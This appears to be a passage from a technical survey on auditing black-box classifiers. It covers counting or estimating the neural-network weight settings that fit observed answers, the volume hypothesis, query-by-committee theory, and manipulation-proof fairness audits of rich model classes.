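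Counting can also compute a network's average output. In *Fast Quadrature of Neural Networks via #SAT*, Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2026) divide the input space into a fine grid and add a whole number $t$ as an extra input. Their formula is true when $t$ is at least zero and below the network's output, scaled to a whole number. If the scaled outputs at three grid points are 3, 0 and 5, then 3, 0 and 5 values of $t$ qualify, so the formula has eight solutions, the sum of the outputs. If some outputs are negative, a constant is added to make them all nonnegative. A counter can therefore find the sum, and so the average, without visiting the grid points one by one.

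The test networks output zero almost everywhere. For a network with eight inputs and one hidden neuron, counting took 3.9 seconds and was off by 1.5%, while random sampling with 134 million points took 5.1 seconds and was typically off by 48%. With 17 hidden neurons, sampling was more accurate than counting, off by 24% compared with 46%.

An outside auditor can do the sampling but not the counting, because the formula contains the weights, which the auditor can't see. The auditor could train a surrogate and count its inputs, but the result would describe the surrogate rather than the classifier. A regulator with legal access to the weights could use these tools on the classifier itself.

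### Writing the unknown network as a formula

The second count also has a SAT encoding. On a digital computer, a network with finitely many bits per weight runs as a circuit of logic gates, which can be written in CNF. Feischl and colleagues give each gate a variable and add clauses that force it to the correct value, so the circuit's free inputs determine every gate's value. To count networks instead of inputs, the auditor makes the weight bits the free inputs and fixes the features to those of a queried applicant. For each answer, the auditor adds another copy of the circuit with the same weight variables and a clause that requires the label the model returned. The satisfying assignments then correspond one to one with the weight settings that fit all the answers.

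We can estimate the size of this formula for a network with about 76,000 one-bit weights, such as one with 784 input pixels, 97 hidden neurons and one output neuron. If the auditor has 600 answers, the formula contains 600 copies of the network. In each copy, every weight contributes one term to a neuron's sum. If inputs and weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, a first-layer term is the weight or its negation, because the pixel is known. Adding the terms takes about one *full adder* per weight. A full adder is a small circuit that turns three bits into a sum bit and a carry bit. Encoding it takes two new variables and 14 clauses, eight for the sum and six for the carry. The total is about $76{,}000 \times 600 \times 2 \approx 91$ million variables and $76{,}000 \times 600 \times 14 \approx 640$ million clauses.

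| | SAMCAL's largest formula | Network with 600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Variables that describe the rule | 91 | 76,000 |
| All variables | 1,115 | about 91 million |
| Clauses | 10,501 | about 640 million |
| Parity constraints needed for an estimate | about 45 | about 75,400 |

The network's formula has roughly 60,000 times as many clauses as the largest one Huang and Jin report. It would take about nine gigabytes, which an ordinary computer could store. A formula within SAMCAL's reported range could describe a network of 25 binary weights with 25 answers, but an auditor could instead try all 33.6 million settings of those weights.

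A more compact encoding would reduce the size. For the first layer, the auditor could use the built-in constraints of Yang and colleagues with the roles of weights and inputs reversed, and the output neuron would need only 97 extra variables per answer. The 600 copies would then take about 58,800 neuron constraints instead of 640 million clauses. But the benchmarks of Yang and colleagues all fix the weights, so they don't show how well the solver would perform when the weights are unknown.

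The last row of the table shows a difficulty that no encoding removes. If each answer halves the number of weight settings, $2^{75{,}400}$ remain after 600 answers. ApproxMC has to add about 75,400 random parity constraints, each on about 38,000 weights, before few enough settings are left to list. Roughly $2^{606}$ settings meet these constraints, and the solver has to find the ones that also get all 600 labels right, which is about one in $2^{600}$. Ordinary training usually fits 600 answers easily because it can adjust all 76,000 weights. It can't search among the settings that meet the parity constraints, since changing a single weight violates about half of the constraints.

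Dynamic programming doesn't get around this either. In a tree, each answer concerns only one side of a test, so the two sides can be counted separately, but in a fully connected network every answer depends on every weight. Even for a single neuron with 784 binary weights, a program that goes through the weights one by one has to keep a running total for each answer. One answer needs at most 785 totals, but 600 answers can need up to $785^{600}$ combinations of totals. An auditor who wants a number for networks of this size therefore has to estimate, by sampling, the share of weight settings that fits the answers.

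## Can the neural networks that fit the answers be counted?

Like linear classifiers, most neural networks have real-valued weights, so an auditor has to measure the volume of the weight settings that fit the answers instead of counting them. But this volume depends on how the auditor measures it, and researchers can only estimate parts of it for most networks.

### Same rules, same answers, different volumes

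Suppose a lender's model approves applicants whose credit score, from 0 to 1, is above a cut-off. It rejects someone with a score of 0.5, so the cut-off is at least 0.5. If the auditor spreads the candidates evenly over all possible cut-offs, half of them survive. But a network might compute the cut-off as the product of two weights, each between 0 and 1. The possible rules and the model's answer are the same, but if the auditor spreads the candidates evenly over the two weights instead, only 15% survive, because the product of two such numbers is usually small.

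Volumes can also be infinite. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the incoming weights of such a neuron and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose that two positive weights $a$ and $b$ matter only through their product, and that the answers require the product to be between 1 and 2. For each value of $a$, the other weight can be anywhere from $1/a$ to $2/a$, so the surviving pairs fill an area of

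$$\int_0^\infty \left(\frac{2}{a} - \frac{1}{a}\right) da = \infty.$$

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, ran into infinite volumes in practice. No test image in their dataset of handwritten digits uses certain pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the results. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure volume with the bell-shaped distribution from which training software draws a network's initial weights. Every region then has a finite volume, which is the probability that a newly initialized network falls inside it. But an outside auditor doesn't know how the company initialized its network, and a different distribution would give different volumes.

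Reordering neurons creates duplicates too. A layer of 64 different neurons can be ordered in $64!$, or about $10^{89}$, ways without changing the rule, but if the neurons are all identical, every ordering gives the same weights. Volume therefore favours some rules over others, as counting trees does.

### A single neuron with random inputs

Physicists worked out the volume for a single neuron in the late 1980s. Elizabeth Gardner asked what fraction of the weight vectors on a sphere let a neuron with $N$ inputs classify $p$ random inputs correctly. *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (2025) calls this fraction the Gardner volume. If the labels are coin tosses, the volume typically shrinks to zero once there are two labels per weight, so a neuron with 784 inputs can fit about 1,568 random labels. If the labels come from a hidden neuron of the same kind, some volume always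 remains, because the hidden neuron fits them.

The calculation gives the average logarithm of the volume as $N$ goes to infinity. It assumes random inputs and a hidden neuron drawn from the same distribution that defines the volume. Under the second assumption, swapping the hidden neuron with a random survivor doesn't change any average, as *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) explains.

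*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) used this theory to compare random questions with chosen ones. It introduced the committee method that Freund and colleagues later analysed. The learner draws $2k$ random survivors and looks for an input that half of them approve and half refuse. As $k$ grows, each question comes closer to halving the volume.

For a single neuron, the error can be estimated from the volume of the surviving weights. If the survivors' weights lie within a small angle $\theta$ of the hidden neuron's, they disagree with it on a share of inputs proportional to $\theta$, and the volume shrinks like $\theta^N$. With error $\varepsilon$, the volume is therefore roughly $\varepsilon^N$, so $N$ questions that each halve the volume together halve the error. With random questions, the error falls only in inverse proportion to their number. After 100,000 random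 questions about a neuron with 784 inputs, an auditor needs another 100,000 to halve the error, while 784 questions that each halve the volume would be enough.

Halving the volume did not have this effect for the lender with two branches, because all the questions could concern one branch. Here the committee chooses its questions from random inputs, which cut the region from all directions. However, Seung and colleagues found that a two-member committee did hardly better than random questions until there was about one question per weight. Finding a question also takes longer as the audit proceeds, because two random survivors disagree on fewer inputs, only about one in 100 when the error is 1%.

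*Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019) adds that exact halving needs an infinitely large committee, uniform sampling of the survivors and an unlimited supply of inputs. The guarantee that the error falls exponentially also requires each question to provide at least a fixed amount of information on average. According to *Structural query-by-committee* (2018), earlier work proved this for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, but real loan applications are not distributed that way.

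### Extending the theory to several layers

Sollich, in *Learning from minimum entropy queries in a large committee machine* (1996), extended the analysis to a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron receives its own part of the input, and the output is their majority vote. With questions that halve the volume, the error again falls exponentially, but the auditor needs twice as many questions per weight as for a single neuron for the same reduction, because votes are often close. If every hidden neuron is wrong on 1% of inputs, the vote of a very large committee is wrong on about 6.4%.

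Sollich also tested a way of constructing questions that needs less computation and treats each hidden neuron separately. It reduced the volume at the same rate as exact halving, but its error was about 4% lower in the long run. So even in this idealized network, two auditors with the same volume left can have different errors.

For decades, the theory of these simple networks covered only special cases, such as networks with very few hidden neurons or with so many that the hidden weights barely change in training. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) covers one hidden layer with any number of neurons, in the limit where there are very many examples but the network needs to fit each one only loosely.

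Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, analyse networks with several layers, each about as wide as the input, when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights. They calculate the average logarithm of a quantity that generalizes the volume to noisy answers. The theory predicts that the best possible learner finds only a quadratic approximation to the hidden network until the number of examples passes a threshold. The learner's hidden neurons then begin to match those of the hidden network, either one by one or all together, depending on how strongly each affects the output. Early layers match before later ones.

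Even when the answers contain enough information, a program may not be able to extract it. For some hidden networks, such as those whose output weights take only a few values, no algorithm that Barbier and colleagues tried improved on the quadratic approximation. They argue that doing so can take time exponential in the number of inputs.

The theory assumes that the learner knows the hidden network's architecture and the distribution of its weights, and that the network is very large. It also relies on an unproved hypothesis about the outputs, which simulations support. It doesn't cover standard activation functions in networks with three or more hidden layers. The answers are noisy numbers, from which an auditor can learn more than from labels.

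Even where all these assumptions hold, the result describes only a typical hidden network. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) contrasts this approach with statistical learning theory, which deals with the worst case and therefore often gives much weaker bounds. An auditor certifying one company's model needs a statement that holds for that model, which an average over random networks doesn't provide.

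### A random walk through the fitting networks

For a particular network and set of answers, one can instead explore the weight settings by computer. Even small networks have too many settings to list. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that visiting all $2^{100}$ settings of a neuron with 100 binary weights would take more than $10^{13}$ years at one setting per nanosecond. Drawing settings at random doesn't work either, because so few of them fit the answers. If a random network has an independent 10% chance of getting each of 600 ten-way labels right, about one in $10^{600}$ fits them all.

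Mele and colleagues used the *Wang-Landau algorithm*, a method from physics, to estimate how many settings of small binary networks make each possible number of errors. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied it to much larger networks and also tracked accuracy on new images. They estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of weight settings that label $A$ training images and $Q$ test images correctly. The program starts by treating all values of $g$ as equal, then takes a random walk through the settings:

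1. It flips a few random weights, usually three to nine, and computes the accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$ of the new network.
2. It moves to the new network with probability $\min(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$ and otherwise stays where it is.
3. It multiplies the estimate of $g$ for its current accuracies by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718. This makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When it has visited all pairs of accuracies about equally often, it clears the record of visits, replaces $f$ with $\sqrt{f}$ and continues. It stops once $\ln f$ is at most $2^{-17}$, when further corrections are tiny.

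Suppose 1,000 times as many networks have accuracy X as have accuracy Y. An ordinary random walk would spend 1,000 times as long at X as at Y. Once the estimates reflect the true ratio, the program accepts every proposed move from X to Y but only one in 1,000 from Y to X, so it visits both equally often. It can therefore reach extremely rare networks and estimate how rare they are.

Pakman and colleagues studied three networks with 75,958 to 151,862 binary weights. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing. To make the computation manageable, they considered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range around the most common value. They divided this range among four or six overlapping walks, each run on its own graphics processor.

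The table shows the results for MNIST. The first number in each pair is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. The second is the average accuracy after training with gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

| Network | Weights | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75,958 | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
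| Deeper | 76,282 | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| Wider | 151,862 | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |

An auditor can treat the training images as queries and their correct labels as the answers of a hidden classifier that never makes mistakes. After 600 answers, a typical base network that fits them all still misclassifies about a quarter of new images. The walks cover surviving networks whose accuracies span about ten percentage points, so a network at the top of that range must label at least a tenth of the test images differently from one at the bottom.

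The results don't give the number of networks that fit. The algorithm determines $g$ only up to an unknown constant factor, so it shows only how much more common one accuracy is than another. Mele and colleagues could determine this factor because their walks covered every possible number of errors, and the counts had to add up to the total number of weight settings. Pakman and colleagues covered only a small part of the range, for which the total is unknown. An auditor who needed just the count could ignore test accuracy and extend the walk to all 601 possible training scores, from 0 to 600, but this would take more computation.

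These estimates also lack the error guarantee that ApproxMC's have. The Wang-Landau algorithm converges if it runs long enough, but there is no bound on its error when it stops. Pakman and colleagues show how much the curves vary over four runs in one of their settings. That variation gives a rough idea of the random error, but it wouldn't reveal a region that every run missed.

The longest run, for the wider network with 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours, or nearly 27 days. The corresponding run for the base network took 304 hours. If an auditor repeated the base network's run after each of 100 further answers to choose the next question, the computation would take about three and a half years.

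### How much 600 answers can rule out

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of the missing count. Each weight setting of the base network produces exactly one list of 600 labels, and there are $10^{600}$, or about $2^{1993}$, possible lists. The $2^{75{,}958}$ settings are therefore divided among at most $2^{1993}$ lists, which leaves an average of at least about

$$2^{75{,}958 - 1{,}993} = 2^{73{,}965}$$

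settings for each list. In other words, 600 answers carry at most about 1,993 bits, while a weight setting takes 75,958 bits to describe.

This is an average over lists of answers, so fewer settings, or none, may fit a particular list. But the lists that few settings fit account for only a small share of all settings, so if the hidden network is itself a random weight setting, the chance that fewer than $2^{73{,}945}$ settings fit its answers is below one in a million. A trained network is not a random setting, so the company's model could still give a list of answers that unusually few settings fit.

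The limit applies to any 600 inputs, however carefully the auditor chooses them. An auditor would need at least 22,866 answers to bring the average down to one setting per list, even if every answer were as informative as possible.

Treating reordered versions of a network as duplicates barely lowers the exponent. The base network has six image filters and 64 hidden neurons, and reordering them gives at most $6! \cdot 64!$, or about $2^{305}$, versions of each network. Counting each network once still leaves about $2^{73{,}660}$ settings. Some of these may be equivalent in other ways, so the exponent, like a count of trees, doesn't measure how much of the rule is unknown.

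The total number of settings also limits how often an auditor who guesses with random survivors is wrong. The bound from Haussler and colleagues is again $\ln(1/w)$ errors on average, where $w$ is the hidden rule's share of all settings. A rule that the base network can express has at least one setting, so the bound is at most $75{,}958 \ln 2$, or about 52,650 errors, while MNIST has only 70,000 images. The bound would be much lower for a rule with many settings, but the auditor doesn't know how many the hidden rule has.

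### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a smaller quantity, the volume of the region around a single trained network in which other networks behave almost identically. They compare the networks' predictions using the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A setting of the weights belongs to the region if the average divergence never exceeds a small threshold along the straight line from the trained network to that setting.

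Their program picks a random direction in the space of weights and uses binary search to find the distance $r$ at which the behaviour changes too much. If the network has $n$ weights, the ordinary volume of the region is

$$\mathrm{vol} = B_n \cdot \mathbb{E}[r^n],$$

where $B_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all directions. They then adapt the formula to the distribution of initial weights.

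The average is hard to estimate because $r$ is raised to the power $n$, the number of weights. With 31 million weights, increasing $r$ by 1% multiplies $r^n$ by about $10^{134{,}000}$. A few directions in which the region extends unusually far therefore account for almost all of the average, and a random sample nearly always misses them. The estimates are correct on average, but any single one is likely to be far too small.

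Suppose, for example, that the region is an ellipsoid whose half-width is 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the rest. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has components along all the axes, so the narrow ones make it leave the region at a distance of about 1.4. For a network with 4,810 weights, the smallest that Scherlis and Belrose tested, the typical estimate of the volume would be too small by a factor of about $10^{4{,}086}$.

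To reduce this error, Scherlis and Belrose sample more often from directions in which changes seem to have little effect, using information that common training software already collects. This gave much larger estimates for some networks. Larger estimates are almost certainly more accurate, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$. They say they still don't know how close their best estimates are to the truth.

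For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that the probability of drawing a network from this region at random is

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^8}},$$

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers often use to store a weight. Either the estimate is much too low or training has moved many weights to values that the initial distribution makes very unlikely. The threshold was 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits), and they measured behaviour on 20 passages of text.

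This figure doesn't limit the volume of all the networks that fit a set of answers. Reordering Pythia's neurons gives equally good networks elsewhere in the space, and completely different networks may fit the same answers. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) makes the related point that the solutions training finds may each occupy a small volume if there are enough of them. The volume around one fitting network is therefore a lower bound on the total, but an auditor who wants to show that little remains unknown needs an upper bound.

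The lower bound gives a minimum for $w$, so the inequality from Haussler and colleagues limits the number of wrong guesses. But even if we treat all the networks in Pythia's region as one rule, the limit is about 830 million wrong guesses. The auditor also couldn't compute this limit from outside, because the program has to start from the trained weights.

Local volumes are more informative when compared between networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of them with an extra objective that made it do badly on new images. By the end of training, that network had the smaller local volume, even when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, on which both networks did well.

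### Does training choose networks by volume?

Suppose an auditor could measure volumes perfectly and found that 90% of the fitting volume approves a certain applicant. The company's model would approve that applicant with a probability of 90% if training picked a fitting network at random by volume. Training might instead favour some fitting networks over others. For two groups of networks, $A$ and $B$, Scherlis and Belrose split the odds into two parts:

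$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)} + \log\frac{\mathrm{density}(A)}{\mathrm{density}(B)}.$$

The density is the probability that training ends in a group, divided by the group's volume. If training is 20 times as likely to end in a given volume of refusing networks as in the same volume of approving ones, the odds of approval fall from 9:1 to 9:20, and the probability falls from 90% to 31%.

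According to the *volume hypothesis*, trained networks do well on new data mainly because networks that generalize well occupy most of the fitting volume. Almost any method that fits the training data would then find one. Researchers test the hypothesis with *Guess and Check*, which draws random weights until a network fits. This method picks each fitting network with probability proportional to its volume.

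Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that Guess and Check generalized about as well as gradient descent. Two years later, Peleg and Hein attributed that result to details of the experiment, such as how the networks were initialized, and found that Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent. They could use at most 32 training examples with two labels, because the number of guesses needed grows quickly with each added example.

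Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with larger datasets in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They estimated volumes with an algorithm related to Wang-Landau. On four tasks, the most common kind of network that fit the data generally did as well as or better than networks from ordinary training. The advantage was smaller in wider networks.

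Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the disagreement. In their base network, gradient descent was ahead by 30 percentage points with 30 images but by only 13.5 with 600. But for the deeper network on MNIST, the gap grew from 8 points with 300 images to nearly 13 with 600. The remaining gaps are large. The number of fitting networks falls steeply on both sides of the most common accuracy, so networks as good as those from gradient descent are probably a tiny share of the volume. For these networks and datasets, an auditor who used volumes as probabilities would be wrong about what training produces. The evidence concerns small networks with binary weights, and the gap might close with more data.

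Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. They study *matrix factorization*, in which a learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by writing it as a product of matrices, each of which acts as a layer. The true table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few basic patterns.

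As the layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. Earlier work proved that gradient descent generalizes well in this kind of problem, so the two methods differ when layers are wide. But as the network gets deeper, with suitable scaling and no nonlinear step between layers, Guess and Check approaches perfect generalization. The product of many random matrices tends to have very low rank, so random guesses in a deep network tend to be simple tables.

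Scherlis and Belrose report results that broadly favour the volume hypothesis, but they think its strongest form is probably false for real networks. Within a region of good solutions, training moves quickly along directions in which the error changes steeply and slowly along the others, so the networks it produces cluster in ways that volume doesn't predict. They find it more plausible that the probability of training ending in a given region is roughly proportional to that region's volume. That would give the auditor usable probabilities only if all the networks within each region gave the applicant the same decision.

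Training can also produce networks that generalize worse than a typical network that fits the data. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but generalizes to new data only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass. Gradient descent gets stuck in solutions that fit but generalize badly, although the high-volume solutions generalize well. Gradient descent did better than a typical fitting network in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, but during grokking it does worse for a long time. An auditor therefore can't use a standard correction to turn volumes into probabilities, and would need to know how the company trained its model and when it stopped training.

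## Does choosing queries well help when the audited model can fit any labels?

An auditor who can't recover a lender's whole rule may still be able to answer one question about it, such as whether the lender approves applicants over forty as often as younger ones. Yan and Zhang design audits to do this. The auditor keeps querying until the property diameter, the difference between the largest and smallest fairness gaps among the surviving rules, is at most $2\epsilon$.

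This can take fewer questions than finding the rule. Suppose the lender uses at most one of income, age and savings, which leaves eight candidate rules. Identifying one of eight takes at least three questions, but two are enough to determine the age gap. The auditor asks about 000 and 010, who differ only in age. If they get different labels, the lender decides by age alone and the gap is 1 or −1. If they get the same label, the gap is zero, because none of the three surviving rules uses age, although those rules disagree about six of the eight profiles.

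### The cost of the best plan

Yan and Zhang define the cost of a version space as the number of questions that the best plan needs in the worst case. The cost is zero if the property diameter is already small enough. Otherwise it is one more than the cost of what the best question leaves:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(V) = 1 + \min_x \max\left(\mathrm{Cost}(V_x^0),\, \mathrm{Cost}(V_x^1)\right).$$

As before, $V_x^0$ and $V_x^1$ are the surviving rules that refuse and approve applicant $x$. The auditor picks the question whose less helpful answer leaves the lowest remaining cost. In the example, any first answer leaves four rules, one of which decides by age, so the auditor needs a second question and the cost is 2. No deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer questions, because if two rules fit the same answers and their gaps are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, any estimate is wrong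 by more than $\epsilon$ for at least one of them.

Yan and Zhang compare this number of queries with the number two simpler methods need. The first is random sampling. If the auditor draws on the order of $\ln|H|/\epsilon^2$ applicants from each group, the gap in the sample is likely to be within $\epsilon$ of the true gap for every rule in the class at once. Some fixed list of that length must therefore work for every rule, so the best plan needs no more queries than that, up to a constant factor.

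The second is the mellow approach, which draws random applicants but asks only about those on whom the surviving rules disagree. The number of questions it needs depends on the *disagreement coefficient* $\theta$. If we take all the rules that differ from a given rule on at most a share $r$ of applicants, the applicants on whom any of these rules disagree make up at most a share $\theta r$. The coefficient is 2 for a single credit-score cut-off, but it can be as large as $1/\epsilon$ for rules that approve at most one profile. The best plan needs at most on the order of $\theta \ln|H| \ln(1/\epsilon)$ questions, so when $\theta$ is small, extra precision takes few additional questions.

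For a small class, even random queries can shrink the property diameter quickly. Yan and Zhang show that if two rules disagree on a share $\alpha$ of the population, their gaps differ by at most $\alpha/p$, where $p$ is the smaller group's share. With two equal groups, a tree that is wrong about at most 2.5% of applicants therefore has a gap within five percentage points of the true gap. For trees of depth four over 20 features, the earlier bound shows that $(56.0+3.0)/0.025$, or about 2,360, random queries are enough to ensure this for every surviving tree with 95% confidence.

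Choosing queries well helps most when the class has few parameters and the auditor wants high precision. Yan and Zhang analyze linear classifiers with $d$ features when each group's features follow a known normal distribution. The auditor uses binary search along each feature to find where the label changes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about $d$ queries, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for random sampling, where $\epsilon$ is the target error. With ten features and an error of one percentage point, those figures are 10 and 10,000. Yan and Zhang also prove that no method can do much better than the smaller of $d$ and $1/\epsilon^2$.

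### A practical substitute for the best plan

Computing the best plan is much harder than following it. Yan and Zhang prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even approximating the number of queries it requires to within a factor of $0.3\ln|H|$ is infeasible, including for a program that has time to list every rule in the class.

Their practical algorithm instead tests one guess at a time:

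1. A learning program proposes a rule based on the answers so far.
2. The auditor builds a set of inputs that would settle the gap if the model agreed with the proposed rule on all of them. To do this, a program searches for the rules with the largest and smallest gaps that still agree with the proposal on the set. If these gaps are too far apart, it adds inputs on which one of the two rules differs from the proposal.
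3. The auditor queries the model on the whole set. If every label matches, the audit is finished. Otherwise the learning program uses the mismatches to propose a new rule.

If the learning program always proposes the majority vote of the surviving hypotheses, each mismatch eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most $\log_2|H|$ wrong proposals. The query bound is the number of queries in the best plan multiplied by $\log_2|H|$ and two further logarithms. For the 20-feature trees, these three factors multiply to about 70,000, so the bound exceeds the number of possible inputs if the best plan needs 15 or more queries.

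In experiments, the algorithm did better than this bound suggests. Yan and Zhang trained linear models on COMPAS and on a set of student records, and allowed 20 to 120 queries. Their algorithm left the smallest property diameter at every budget. For estimating the current gap, either their algorithm or the mellow approach generally beat random sampling, but neither always beat the other. The diameters are approximate because Yan and Zhang searched for the extreme rules by training models, and a search that misses the most extreme rule underestimates the diameter.

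### Why the guarantee is stronger than an accurate estimate

Suppose a lender refuses everyone under forty and could approve any subset of a million older applicants. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 random queries about the older group are enough to estimate the gap in approval rates between the groups to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. If the model refuses all 24, the auditor can report a gap close to zero.

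However, a rule that refuses those 24 people and approves the other 999,976 also fits the answers. To rule out every gap more than 25 points from the estimate, the auditor must reduce the diameter to 0.5, which takes half a million queries. A deterministic plan for estimating the gap has the same problem, because a rule that refuses only the people in the plan gives the same answers as one that refuses everyone.

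Random sampling avoids this problem during the audit because the lender's rule doesn't depend on which applicants the auditor draws, but it gives no protection if the lender switches rules afterwards. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if its estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value for every rule in the class that gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) extends this idea. Its auditor estimates the gap and describes which models in a known class of possible updates would leave the gap unchanged. The auditor does not need to know the current model's class. Neither guarantee covers a provider that answers auditors differently from customers, a problem that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses.

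### If every labelling is possible

All these savings come from excluding some rules in advance. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) calculate what happens when the class contains every possible labelling of the population.

Suppose the auditor has asked about a share $a$ of one group and a share $b$ of the other. Let $u$ and $v$ be the approvals found so far, each as a share of its whole group. The answers don't restrict anyone else's label, so the largest possible gap comes from approving everyone unasked in the first group and refusing everyone unasked in the second:

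$$(u + 1 - a) - v.$$

Doing the opposite gives the smallest possible gap:

$$u - (v + 1 - b).$$

When we subtract the second from the first, $u$ and $v$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu(V) = 2 - (a+b).$$

The diameter therefore doesn't depend on the answers or on which members of each group the auditor chose. In the original loan example with all 256 rules, the auditor asked about one of the four profiles in each age group. The formula gives $2 - \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 1.5$, which matches the width of the range from −0.5 to 1 in that example.

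After the auditor queries 10% of each group, the diameter is still 1.8 out of a possible 2. To certify the gap to within five percentage points, the auditor needs a diameter of 0.1, which requires querying 95% of each group. If each group has a million people, that is 1.9 million queries. By contrast, about 3,000 random queries would estimate the current gap to the same precision with 95% confidence.

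The auditor can still choose how to divide the questions between the groups. If one group has 300 members and the other 700, asking 100 questions about the smaller group leaves a diameter of 1.67, while dividing them proportionally leaves 1.8. But the auditor can get the same result by picking members of the smaller group at random, so choosing individuals carefully adds nothing. The same holds for an auditor who knows nothing about the model's class, because every labelling is then a candidate.

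### Classes that can fit many labels

Godinot and colleagues also study a class between these extremes. A *dictionary* with memory $m$ stores the labels of $m$ inputs and refuses all others, so the class contains every rule that approves at most $m$ inputs. Let $m'$ be $m$ minus the number of approvals found so far. If the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, of whom the auditor has not asked about $r_A$ and $r_B$, the diameter is

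$$\frac{\min(r_A, m')}{n_A} + \frac{\min(r_B, m')}{n_B}.$$

When the memory is small, a query's effect depends on its answer. For 1,000 inputs in groups of 300 and 700 and a memory of 50, the diameter starts at 0.24. Each approval the auditor finds lowers it by about 0.005, but a refusal doesn't change it. An auditor who can guess which applicants the model approves therefore does better than one who chooses queries at random.

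When $m'$ exceeds the number of unasked inputs in each group, the formula is the same as the one for all labellings. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 questions, Godinot and colleagues found that the best audit set had no advantage over a random one when the memory exceeded about 700.

Large models can cause this problem even if they can't produce every labelling of the population. Many can fit any labels on their training examples, even random ones, and still predict well on other examples, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. Godinot and colleagues consider a class of models that can match any answers in an audit and still separate the two groups almost perfectly among everyone else, with either group getting the positive label.

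Suppose the auditor asks about 10% of each of two equal groups, and such a model errs on 10% of the remaining people. These errors can lower the largest gap and raise the smallest by at most 0.18 each. The diameter is therefore at least $1.8 - 0.36 = 1.44$, whichever people the auditor asks about. A random sample of the same size gives a diameter of at most 1.8, so careful selection can lower it by at most 0.36.

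Even an auditor who only wants to estimate the current gap gains little from choosing queries carefully if the class is rich enough. Yan and Zhang prove this for classes whose Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension $d$ is at least 1,600, meaning that they can fit any labels on some set of 1,600 inputs. For any auditing method that makes fewer than order $\min(d, 1/\epsilon^2)$ queries, there is a population and a rule for which its estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$ with probability above 1/8. When $d$ is larger than $1/\epsilon^2$, random sampling is therefore close to optimal in the worst case. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a related lower bound for comparisons among several groups.

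Decision trees of depth 11 also exceed the threshold of 1,600, because they can label each of the $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ profiles over 11 yes/no features independently.

### Capacity in practice

Godinot and colleagues used real data to test 500 settings of four kinds of model: linear models, perceptrons (single artificial neurons), decision trees and *boosted trees*, which add up the outputs of many small trees. They treated each setting, such as a maximum tree depth, as its own hypothesis class.

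They measured a class's *capacity* by labeling a random set of inputs with coin tosses and finding the rule in the class that fits those labels best. The score is the share of labels this rule gets right minus the share it gets wrong, averaged over many trials. This average, called the *Rademacher complexity*, is 1 if the class can fit any labels and near 0 if its best rule does hardly better than guessing.

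They then simulated random audits of 10% of each dataset and estimated the property diameter that remained.

| Dataset | People | Capacity | Diameter after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentPerf (exam results) | 395 | up to 1 for single and boosted trees | close to the maximum for the richest classes |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,172 | at most about 0.2 for every model | rises with capacity, but much less |
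| AdultIncome (income above \$50,000) | 22,268 | up to 1 for single and boosted trees | close to the maximum for the richest classes |

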